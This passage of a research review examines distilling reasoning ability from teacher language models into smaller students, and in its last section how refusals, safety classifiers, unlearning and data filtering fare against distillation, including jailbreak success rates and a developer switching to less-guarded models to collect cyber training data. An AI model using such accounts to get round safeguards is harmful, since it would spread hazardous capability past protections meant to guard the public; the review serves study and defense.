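DeepSeek-AI worked mainly with tasks whose answers a program can check, so it could sample several solutions and keep the good ones instead of accepting unchecked ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. Its traces were also much longer than ordinary chatbot answers. On a set of 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens. Each trace gave the student an example of trying an approach, checking it and starting again.

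The base models had also improved, and the choice of base model affects the student's performance. After training on the same 800,000 samples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored slightly higher on AIME than the 70-billion-parameter Llama student.

The two projects differ in all these ways at once, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. They also tested different abilities. A student that has learned to reason carefully can work out the answer to a competition problem, but reasoning won't help it name the singer of a particular song if it never stored that fact. The 2025 results therefore overturn the 2023 pessimism about problem solving, but they provide little evidence against the 2023 finding about factual knowledge.

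### Full traces and bare answers

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, measured directly how much a student loses when it sees no reasoning. They were studying altered traces as a defense, and wanted to know whether a student's developer could get around it by throwing the traces away. Their teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student, which solved 88.8% of GSM8K. They trained three smaller models either on its full traces or on nothing but the final answers, such as "72" for the problem about Natalia's clips:

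| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

The difference is large on GSM8K, at 52.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. It is smaller on MATH, where both Llama students did badly even with full traces. The Qwen student gained much more from the same teacher than the larger Llama student did, another sign of how much the base model matters.

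Part of the gap probably arises because answers-only training made the student worse. A student trained on bare numbers learns to reply with a bare number, so it stops writing the steps that help it calculate. The comparison doesn't include the student before fine-tuning, so it can't separate the benefit of training on traces from the harm of training on answers alone.

When an owner hides a closed model's trace, customers usually still get an explanation, a worked solution or a finished program rather than a bare answer. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* that adding reasoning text to the visible responses of a closed teacher, GPT-5.6-Luna, improved a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH-500. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen student of the same size gained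 68.8 and 33.8 points on the same tests from traces instead of bare answers. The comparison is rough because the teachers and training questions differ, but it suggests that a visible worked solution carries much of what a small student can learn about mathematics from a full trace.

### Choosing the questions and the teacher

Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples (850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science). The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.0% to 69.0%, and its average over twelve tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%. On one of the tests they had held back, a mathematics tournament from February 2025, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.7%, a gain too large to be explained by fitting the recipe to familiar tests.

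Successive versions of the project used about 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples, and their students scored 14.3%, 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0% on AIME 2024. The first student scored no better than the model did before fine-tuning. The amount of data doesn't account for the whole rise, because the questions also improved between versions and the last version used a different teacher. Two other projects, s1 and LIMO, used only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples each.

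Choosing harder training questions helped the student. Guha and colleagues had a model rate the difficulty of programming questions and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which a model gave the longest answers. In mathematics and programming, the best of these methods raised average scores by 4 to 6 points compared with choosing questions at random.

The choice of subject had a less obvious effect. In one set of experiments, they trained separate students on 31,600 examples from a single subject, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The averages below use the same eight tests throughout:

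| Training questions | Mathematics tests | Science tests | Programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 46.3% | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Mathematics only | 71.6% | 53.2% | 10.9% |
| Programming only | 58.7% | 44.6% | 29.5% |

Training on mathematics helped with science but made the student worse at programming, while training on programming helped with everything. This is probably because the student picks up general habits, such as checking its work, along with skills specific to the subject. Some of the science gain may only reflect better-formatted answers. The untrained student scored 24.6% on GPQA Diamond, about what guessing would score, and a model can score that low just by not stating its choice clearly.

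QwQ-32B was a substantially better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 beats it by 23 points on JEEBench, a test built from Indian engineering entrance exams. With mathematics questions, DeepSeek-R1's student averaged 64.8% on the mathematics tests, 6.8 points below QwQ-32B's student. A student trained on programming answers from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged 0.5% on the programming tests, far below the untrained model. A developer therefore can't choose a teacher from a leaderboard and has to train a few trial students first.

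### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Researchers call one explanation the capacity gap: a teacher can become so good that a small student can no longer imitate it well. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They summarized the results in a formula that can be written as

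student's loss = teacher's loss + M × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

Each loss measures how well a model predicts ordinary human text, and lower is better. N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. As N and D grow without limit, the bracket shrinks to zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

The capacity gap comes from M, which depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by training on human text, and which grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. The student benefits at first, but beyond some point the second term rises faster than the first falls, and the student gets worse. The larger the student, the better the teacher can be before this happens. The formula predicted students' losses to within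 about 1%.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one trained briefly if both predict text equally well. In some of their runs, the student outperformed its teacher. They also found that ordinary training on human text catches up with distillation when the student has enough data.

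The students in these experiments started from scratch and learned from the teacher's full probabilities on web text, whereas a customer who buys a model's answers fine-tunes a pretrained model on text alone. The formula explains why a better teacher might make the student worse, but nobody can use its constants to predict how much a given student will gain from a commercial model's replies.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over five tests. Some solutions were long traces from a reasoning model, and others were short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. A Qwen student with 1.5 billion weights scored 27.0 with the long traces and 34.2 with the short solutions. One with 32 billion weights scored 73.0 with the long traces and 59.3 with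 the short solutions. In both the Qwen and Llama families, all the students with 3 billion weights or fewer did better with short solutions, and all the larger ones did better with long traces.

The size of the teacher mattered less. The smallest Qwen student scored 3.5 points lower with solutions from a 72-billion-weight teacher than with solutions from a 3-billion-weight one, and the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student scored 0.8 points lower. The smallest Llama student, with 1 billion weights, lost 1.9 points. Every other student did better with the large teacher, though for some the difference was under a point. This part of the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's summary, which counts all models of up to 3 billion weights among those that struggle.

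More data might also have helped the small students. They trained on 7,500 problems, and even 17,000 examples did not raise the AIME score of Guha and colleagues' much larger student. DeepSeek's smallest student learned from long traces and solved 83.9% of MATH-500, but it had 800,000 samples. Prior knowledge also matters. A small Qwen model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general one of the same size.

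Mixing long traces with short solutions is a simple remedy for the capacity gap. Li, Yue and colleagues used one long trace for every four short solutions, and a 3-billion-weight Qwen student scored 45.9, compared with 40.3 on long traces alone and 43.4 on short solutions alone. Ma and colleagues found a similarly modest penalty when they replaced their 7-billion-weight teacher with a 120-billion-weight one. The new teacher was more accurate on GSM8K (93.5% instead of 88.8%), but the student, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. The capacity gap typically lowers a small student's score by a few points, which its developer can recover by mixing the data or choosing a different teacher. The gap gives the owner of a strong model little protection, especially against developers with larger students.

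### Facts, programs and long tasks

The weakest results are still in factual knowledge. Guha and colleagues tested their student on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. The untrained 7-billion-weight model scored 12.7%, and the student scored 10.2% after training on 1.2 million examples. None of the seven other reasoning models in the comparison beat the untrained model either. Scores this low may be little better than guessing, so the drop means little. Still, the training had no measurable effect on this test, though it more than quadrupled the student's AIME score.

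Programming looks more promising, including with recent closed teachers. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples from agentic coding sessions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Wang also gave the same prompts to Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the student's own family, and trained a second student on its replies. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, Fable 5's student scored 64.6% and Qwen3.8-Max's scored 47.0%. On MBPP+, a similar test, the students scored 52.4% and 24.6%, respectively. On three tests of general knowledge and reading, they scored within about a point of each other.

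In this case the stronger teacher was clearly better for a student of moderate size. But the evidence is thin, because Wang trained each student only once and the scores swung widely during training. Fable 5's student scored 66.5% on HumanEval+ after 600 steps, 33.5% after 1,200 and 64.6% at the end. The training examples also came from long agent sessions, while the tests required only short programs.

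Short tests can also overstate how much of the gap between student and teacher has been closed, because errors accumulate over long tasks. If the teacher gets 99.5% of steps right and training raises the student from 95% to 98%, the student has closed two thirds of the gap on single steps but only 21% of it on a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row.

Direct tests on long tasks show partial gains. Li, Qiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter software agent, and their best method raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved from 7.7% to 29.8%.

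## Does the student learn something new or use what it already had?

Pretraining usually exposes a model to far more mathematics than it can use, so a jump in its score after fine-tuning has two possible explanations. On the acquisition account, the teacher's answers add knowledge or skill that the student lacked. On the elicitation account, the student already had the ability from pretraining, and the answers bring it out. For example, a student that fails the problem about Natalia's clips may not understand that "half as many" calls for division, or it may be able to divide but write down a total without working through the months.

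If the teacher's answers only draw out what the student already has, gains should level off after a small number of answers. Mistakes in the answers should do little harm, as long as the answers still show a good way of working. Gains should also spread to other subjects, because working step by step helps wherever the student knows the material. If the answers teach something new, gains should keep growing with more data, the student should pick up the teacher's mistakes, and the improvement should stay close to the subjects covered. Transfer between subjects is the weakest of these tests, since a newly learned skill can also be general.

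### A thousand examples

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from two very small data sets. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They kept 1,000 examples from 50 fields, mostly questions the student had failed to solve, and favored long traces. Fine-tuning the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). The teacher scored 60.0%, so the 1,000 examples closed 70% of the gap between them. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial further gain. A grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct.

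In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same student on 817 examples. They started from tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They collected solutions from people and several models, then picked the ones that explained the hard steps and included checks of their own results. The student's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, and from 27.3% to 75.4% on a Chinese mathematics competition, although the training data contained no problems in Chinese. Its average over ten tests was 72.8%, against 58.3% for the same model trained on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts data set. Ye and colleagues conclude that a few good demonstrations of how to use knowledge are enough when pretraining has already supplied it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 experiment and describes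 reasoning as latent in the pretrained weights.

The gains are real, but "a thousand examples" understates how much training data they took. If a trace runs to 5,000 tokens, a thousand traces hold 5 million, far more than a thousand ordinary chatbot answers would. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 at random, or took the longest or the most varied, AIME scores were around 30% lower on average. If fine-tuning only drew out abilities the student already had, the choice of examples should have mattered less.

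Students trained on more than a thousand examples scored higher. One of the same size reached 63.3% on AIME with 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek's own student reached 72.6% with 800,000. Those two had a different teacher from the student trained on a thousand, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

### Wrong content and disordered steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the training data on purpose. They took 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, made altered versions of the set, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. Some alterations corrupted the content of the steps, for example by replacing digits at random, which can produce lines like "1+1=3". Others kept the individual steps intact but shuffled them, deleted them or swapped in steps from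 other problems. They also trained one copy on a similar number of solutions that ended in wrong answers. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
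| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, written-up solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the untrained student, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

Training on wrong answers lowered the student's score by about 3 points, while training on shuffled traces removed 10 of the 12 points it could have gained. The student trained on fully shuffled traces began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It had copied the wording of careful reasoning without the order that makes it work. These results fit elicitation, since the student seems to learn how to organize a solution from the traces and to rely on its own arithmetic. Li, Cao and colleagues add that LoRA, which trained fewer than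 5% of the parameters, did about as well as full fine-tuning, although earlier work had found LoRA weak at teaching knowledge.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content doesn't, is too strong, since randomizing every digit ruined the student's performance. Random errors are also mild, because they push the student in all directions and largely cancel out. The random digits don't test the effect of a teacher that always makes the same mistake. Such a teacher would give the student something consistent to learn.

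### What many attempts reveal

Li, Cao and colleagues also let the untrained students answer each problem many times and counted the best attempt. A fine-tuned student's single answer was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 untrained ones. Counting the best attempt amounts to measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

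pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. In some sense it has the ability but rarely shows it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used pass@k at large k to measure the limit of what a model can do. If training raises pass@1 without changing pass@256, the student has become more reliable on problems it could already solve. If pass@256 also rises, the student now solves problems it practically never solved before.

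Accuracy and the share of questions a model can solve in many attempts can even move in opposite directions, as a small example in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) shows. One model solves two questions 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of the three 50% of the time. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 60% against 50%. But with 256 attempts per question, it solves about 85% of the questions at least once on average, compared with essentially 100% for the second.

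Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but the trained models typically solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, by contrast, beat its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the likely reason, which is that ordinary reinforcement learning has no successful trace to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails. A teacher can supply a successful trace for the student to learn from.

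Javaheri and colleagues found the same contrast, with distillation improving pass@k at large k more than reinforcement learning did. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy in all five models on which they tried it, none larger than 3 billion weights. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, distillation alone raised accuracy from 10.6% to 13.5%, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 14.7%, and the two together raised it to 21.5%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Apparently, distillation enabled the models to solve more problems when given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the correct answers more frequent.

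Kim and colleagues tested what in the teacher's answers raises pass@k. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 7,500 training questions 256 times each, dropped the questions it never solved, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's answers to the rest. They wanted to pass on ways of reasoning without new knowledge. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but at large k the student's lead over the untrained model disappeared. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 samples, kept its lead. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, against 56.7% for the untrained model, a difference of four problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can do only when it brings new knowledge. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's student also had at least 25 times as many examples, and nobody identified what knowledge was new.

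Even a clear rise in pass@k would not settle whether the student learned something new, because pass@k does not sharply separate rare abilities from absent ones. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve any problem. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Pass@256 then rises from about 3% to 92%. These results would fit either description, a new ability or the elicitation of a very faint one.

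A model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning, and found that a base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. A model that gives more varied answers also has more chances to be right. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so some of distillation's lead at large k may come from variety alone.

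One experiment suggests that pass@k can miss learning altogether. Reinforcement learning barely changed the pass@256 of Kim and colleagues' small model on MATH-500, which went from 97.2% to 97.0%. But the reinforced model's correct answers evidently contained something that the original model's lacked. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%, while fine-tuning it on the reinforced model's correct answers raised it to 74.2%.

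### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy imitated correct traces from Qwen3-32B, and another learned from the same questions by reinforcement learning. Each score averages four tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
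| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Distillation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% where the table has 51.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

The gains from distillation did carry over to other reasoning, though unevenly. Planning rose from 10.7% to 68.6%, while programming fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. Outside reasoning, the student got much worse. Its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell to 2.3%, so low that the student had probably stopped answering in the expected form. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with sharp gains in a few skills and losses in others.

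Later tests are more favorable to distillation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer with a single pass through about 20,000 mathematics traces, then trained for longer. After eight passes, the same base model had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. Many scores outside mathematics fell before they rose, so anyone who stopped early would have concluded that the training was harmful. The training did, however, weaken the students' refusals of harmful requests. For the same number of training steps, using 2,500 examples eight times produced a score of 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% for using 20,000 examples once.

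Ren and colleagues also trained a student only on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The traces contain trying, checking and backing up, but no advanced mathematics or science. The student still improved from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming, and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Arithmetic puzzles are unlikely to have taught the student that science, so the result is very direct evidence that training can elicit abilities a student already has.

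Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave distillation too little data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8% to 43.8%. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did less well, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per question. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers nearly matched reinforcement learning, and adding 98,000 wrong answers made the results equal. Fine-tuning on a mixture of data from two sources did better than reinforcement learning. However, nine tenths of that mixture came from a version of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning. A developer who only buys a teacher's answers would not have that version.

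These results partly support both accounts. Wrong answers helped, which is consistent with the elicitation account. But more data also helped, and Hou and colleagues attribute that benefit to uncommon solution methods. They had a model label the methods in the training answers and found 138. Larger data sets covered more of the rare methods, and students trained on those sets used the rare methods more often and solved more problems with them.

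### Skills and facts

Distinguishing skills from facts eases much of the disagreement. A few demonstrations of a skill, such as checking a result by a second method, can improve answers to many different questions. But the student can reproduce a fact only if the base model learned it in pretraining or the teacher's answers contain it.

The weak factual results of Gudibande and colleagues and of Guha and colleagues fit this division. But the score of Ren and colleagues' student on MMLU-Pro, which draws on knowledge of many fields, rose from 61.8% to 74.4% after training on mathematics alone. The traces can't have supplied facts about other fields, so the student probably made better use of facts it already had.

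Theorems and techniques lie in between. A student that has learned a theorem can apply it widely, but may never have come up with it by itself. The new knowledge that Kim and colleagues had in mind and the rare methods that Hou and colleagues counted are probably of this sort. A large and varied data set is worth having to teach them, even when the student already reasons well.

### How the base model changes the answer

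Examples that elicit ability in one student can do little for another that has less ability to elicit. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 examples. It has the same size and design as the newer student but saw less mathematics, and of lower quality, in pretraining. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, both below the newer model's scores before fine-tuning.

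The student's size also matters. When Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the same 20,000 traces, the one with 14 billion weights improved broadly, those with 8 and 4 billion improved less, and the one with 1.7 billion hardly improved at all, even in mathematics. It kept writing long answers but didn't get more of them right. But size is a poor guide across model families. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but reasons less well. Traces from Countdown, a number game, raised its MATH-500 score by only 0.8 points, while real mathematics traces raised it by 26.6. For Qwen3-14B the gains were 13.7 and 17.3 points, so the Countdown traces produced about four fifths of the improvement that the mathematics traces did.

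Before training, a developer can get some warning of a weak result by letting the base model try each problem several times. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts at each, and Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on long traces then helped it only marginally. Such a student may still improve greatly with enough good examples, as Guha and colleagues' 7-billion-weight student did. But training it takes far more of the teacher's answers than training a strong base model, where a thousand good ones may bring out most of the reasoning ability already there. In either case, the data must supply any facts the base model never learned.

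## What remains after harmful answers are filtered out?

A company that sells a model's answers can hold back dangerous ones by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running separate programs, called classifiers, that check each conversation and block any harmful answers the model still writes.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train a model to refuse in the same way they train it to give any other answer. They adjust its weights to make a refusal more probable after certain prompts, just as they make "24" more probable after "48 / 2 =". This changes which answers the model tends to give, but mostly leaves its ability to give other answers intact. Anthropic describes refusals and classifiers as guarding against dangerous outputs without changing the knowledge stored in the model. Someone who finds a way past these safeguards, known as a jailbreak, can still reach that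 knowledge.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company writes rules on what the model may help with, generates example conversations from them, and trains its classifiers on those conversations. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing use by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

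In the newer version, a probe that needs little computation reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines the prompt and answer together because an answer that seems harmless alone may be harmful in reply to a particular question. The system adds about 1% to the computation required, and in a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports that no attack got answers to all eight forbidden test questions in the detail that an unguarded model would give.

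These are good results against a person who wants the answer to a forbidden question. A student's developer may not need to ask one.

### One answer at a time

A classifier in effect gives each exchange a score that estimates how harmful the answer is as a reply to the prompt, and keeps the exchange from reaching the customer if the score is above a threshold. Limiting the score of each exchange doesn't limit what the whole set can teach, because every exchange the student trains on adjusts the same weights, so the final weights depend on all of them together.

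Suppose a company wanted to keep the solution to Natalia's problem secret and blocked every answer about selling clips. Even if the filter made no mistakes, a student could train on thousands of permitted problems about apples and bus passengers, learn to halve and add, and then work out that Natalia sold 72 clips.

The example works because Natalia's problem needs only a general skill and the numbers in the question. If the problem asked for the total in gross, the student would also have to know that a gross is 144 items. Filtering out a subject is therefore more likely to withhold facts than skills.

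Even with facts, the company can't set the threshold very low, because much dangerous knowledge has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two accounts that used its model Claude for research on venoms and toxins, mostly presented as drug development. The biological classifier, which Anthropic built to stop novices from making known weapons, let nearly all of it through, as intended. Anthropic says no classifier can reliably tell what an expert intends to do with dual-use research, and it favors limiting help with such research to users it has vetted.

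### Dangerous ability from permitted answers

In January 2026, researchers reported that they had closed about 40% of the gap between open-weight models and an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous domain by training the open-weight models on answers that had passed a provider's safeguards.

Anthropic has since reported a similar effect in its own research. It found that a model distilled from a frontier model (one of the most capable available) can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning contributes to nearly every task, so a student that acquires it improves in areas that nobody targeted. This is plausible, since Ren and colleagues' student got better at graduate-level science by training on a number game.

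Anthropic's report doesn't name the teacher or the student, and it gives no test scores, number of exchanges or figure for how much "little" was. Its phrase "can help achieve" could describe a small improvement or a serious one. The report also doesn't mention a comparison with the same student trained on a weaker model's answers, which would show how much of the gain came from the frontier model. If the student had already been trained on plenty of biology in pretraining, almost any good reasoning data might have brought that knowledge out. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject because it is trying to stop rivals from distilling Claude. The finding deserves some weight because it is consistent with the open research on reasoning, but nobody outside the company can judge the size of the effect.

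### The Fable case

Filtering sometimes prevents a distiller from getting the answers it wants. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to collect answers that would teach the model cyber skills. Anthropic says that Zhipu first targeted Claude Fable, which had stronger cyber safeguards than earlier Claude models. The safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu's employees eventually switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers.

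The safeguards covered the ability Zhipu wanted, so the filter blocked the most useful training data. A developer who wanted general reasoning ability would have lost much less. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the Fable data were, and it gives no measurement of what GLM 5.3 learned from any of its teacher models.

The case also shows why one company's filter has a limited effect. Zhipu could turn to other companies' models, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu did distill the cyber capabilities of leading US models. The skill was only as well protected as the least guarded model strong enough to teach it. A filter on final answers may also miss what the reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) stresses that protecting exact reasoning traces is important for cyber safety.

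### A teacher that no longer shows the ability

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the teacher itself had lost an ability, at least on the surface. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) studies unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a chosen ability from a model and keep the rest. Unlearning usually only hides the ability, and a little training on the subject brings it back.

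In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress the Korean. In another, they taught a model all four arithmetic operations, then suppressed multiplication and division. Such a model could add Natalia's 48 and 24 but couldn't halve 48 to get 24. They then distilled each suppressed model into a student of the same design that started with random weights.

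The students learned what their teachers still did, such as English or addition. To find out whether the suppressed abilities were hidden or missing, Lee and colleagues trained every model on the suppressed subject for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and using the fastest recovery. The suppressed teachers recovered quickly. The fresh students took much longer, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the material.

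One suppression method left the arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Another left it with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation helped in both cases, but the student of the first, less cleanly suppressed teacher was less resistant.

Lee and colleagues trained the original model, which still knew Korean, to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. It came to match them almost perfectly, but when they trained it on Korean again, it recovered the language much faster than a fresh student that had learned to give the same outputs. This matters for anyone who distills a commercial model, because two models can behave alike while one is much closer to regaining an ability.

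Distillers usually start from a pretrained open-weight model because it is far cheaper than starting from random weights. A pretrained student already has its own knowledge of a subject, which remains even if the teacher gives no answers about it. Commercial teachers also differ from the ones in these experiments because a classifier blocks some of their answers, but they still have their full knowledge when they write the others. Lee and colleagues' students learned only from the suppressed model, using its full token probabilities, so their results provide little evidence about what a student could learn from an unsuppressed teacher behind a filter.

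The method is more useful to a company that makes smaller versions of its own models, since it can suppress an ability first and distill afterwards. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting over:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise.

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 erases it completely. Lee and colleagues then repaired the damaged model by distilling the suppressed one into it. More damage made the lost ability slower to return, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the model resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation to produce. The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing open-weight model. The method made hazardous knowledge slower to return, but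 the model's average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they gave it too little repair training.

### Filtering what the student reads first

A developer can also remove a subject from the student's pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the filtering.

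The filter first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. One version of the filter removed all the rest. Another did the same in the main stage, but in a final stage of 50 billion tokens it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. The word list flagged 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but when that set included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

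O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. In a harder format where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss of general ability.

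O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred. The researchers say 300 million tokens isn't much. They think the harder part for an attacker would be getting good data, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their data sets and tests.

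The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a student model that has never read that a gross is 144 can work out that 72 clips are half a gross once the prompt includes the definition. This is a serious limit of filtering because many models now work with search tools. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often find the passage without the model.

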